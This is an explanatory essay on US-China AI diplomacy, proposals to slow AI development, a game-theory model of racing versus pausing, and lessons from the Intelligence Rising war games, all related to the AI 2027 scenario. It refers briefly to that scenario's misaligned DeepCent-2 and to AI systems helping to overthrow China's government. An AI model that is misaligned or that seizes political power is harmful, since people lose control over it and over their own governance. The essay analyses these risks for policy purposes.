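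In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both sides. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text used "AI". Neither quoted passage commits either country to slow down or to let the other inspect its datacentres.

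The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi Jinping called for closer coordination to prevent accidents and keep AI under human control. Trump said that AI needed careful handling but was almost entirely positive, and that he opposed "globalist regulation" of it. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

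An incident channel might have helped in AI 2027, where America finds evidence that DeepCent-2 is misaligned and China suspects a trick. But China would still need a reason to believe the warning. The agreement on military decisions covers how armed forces use AI, and would not limit how fast OpenBrain or DeepCent could develop AI. Disputes over chips and export controls also continue. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

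### Proposals to slow everyone down

Amodei considers a halt to AI development impossible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants American law to require safety testing, place independent evaluators inside companies, and block models whose capabilities have outrun their safeguards. A few hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

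Such rules would reduce the risk that an American company loses its lead to another American company because it was careful. They would not bind Chinese companies, so their usefulness depends partly on how far ahead the American companies are. If the American companies were six to 12 months ahead, the US government could require them all to delay for several weeks without letting China take the lead.

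*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 plan for a verified slowdown, proposes an agreement among all major world powers, not just America and China. Several companies in several countries would gradually develop more capable systems. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that the companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work.

This openness would address the shortage of human checkers that holds OpenBrain back, since experts could examine a company's research without joining it. It could also make the race closer, because a company that publishes its methods helps its rivals catch up even if it keeps its weights secret. The plan therefore relies on the agreement to limit what those rivals do with the knowledge.

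Its authors know that governments may not adopt it. Kokotajlo said it was worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

### When a moratorium would serve a country's own interests

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to test the common assumption that each country would do better by racing, whatever the other does. It shows that this depends on how bad a loss of control would be. In the model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. One may win safely, or both may suffer a catastrophe.

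Whether racing or pausing is the better choice depends on the gap between the two states, the advantage of winning, the harm a catastrophe would do, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues assume that pausing is completely safe and that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, whose estimates vary widely.

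As a simplified example, suppose the two states are evenly matched, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. A state that pauses has a 20% chance of beating one that races. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe whose harm to each state is *K*. The table gives the average result for one state.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| **State pauses** | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.12*K* |
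| **State races** | 0.68 − 0.12*K* | 0.425 − 0.15*K* |

Whatever the rival does, racing is better if *K* is below 1.5 and pausing is better if it is above 7.5. Between those values, each state does best by copying the other, so both would keep to a joint pause if they trusted each other and race if they didn't. Verification is most valuable in this range.

If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the thresholds fall to 0.75 and about 5. If racing is safer than Roussel and colleagues assume, with a 5% risk of catastrophe and a safe loss again worth 0, they rise to 6.5 and 27.5. Two governments with the same interests could therefore make opposite choices because they believed different experts.

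These three ranges correspond to what Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. A fourth case, Subversion, can occur when one state is ahead. In this case, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the pursuer races because it sees a chance to overtake. The slowdown ending resembles Subversion, though OpenBrain's lead is too small for the company to feel secure.

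The model shows that a country can support a moratorium out of self-interest. It cannot show that America or China is in the range where a moratorium makes sense, and Roussel and colleagues say the opportunity currently appears limited. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker with two options. Real companies have chosen options in between, such as a six-week delay, without waiting for their government.

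### How players behave in a simulated race

The game Intelligence Rising offers evidence about how people behave in an AI race. Players act as governments and technology companies in the United States and China, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. The companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. An independent expert questioned the three senior facilitators about the patterns they remembered.

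Players often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so no single team won. When one side pulled ahead, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. Stealing model weights or research secrets was among the most common moves. These patterns support AI 2027's assumptions about theft and the danger of war.

Players could cooperate, but usually only when a government forced companies to cooperate or partnered with them. Even after players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they had trouble trusting each other, and deception was common. The facilitators found players acting for China "generally more consistent and rational" in their efforts to reduce risk. They attributed the difference partly to American elections, which could bring in a new leader and upset the previous one's AI policy.

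This counts against the idea that China would always race while America slowed down, but it is weak evidence about the real Chinese government and cannot show how often a real government would keep its word. The players were following the rules of a game that lasted under five hours on average, and no real country's security was at stake. The findings also rely on the memories of three people, who may remember dramatic games better than ordinary ones.

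Running the games made the facilitators more worried about war, and more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. They came to see guaranteed autonomy for both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to success. The treaty in AI 2027's slowdown ending does not protect China's government, which AI systems help to overthrow about two years later. A Chinese leader who expected this outcome would have good reason to keep racing.
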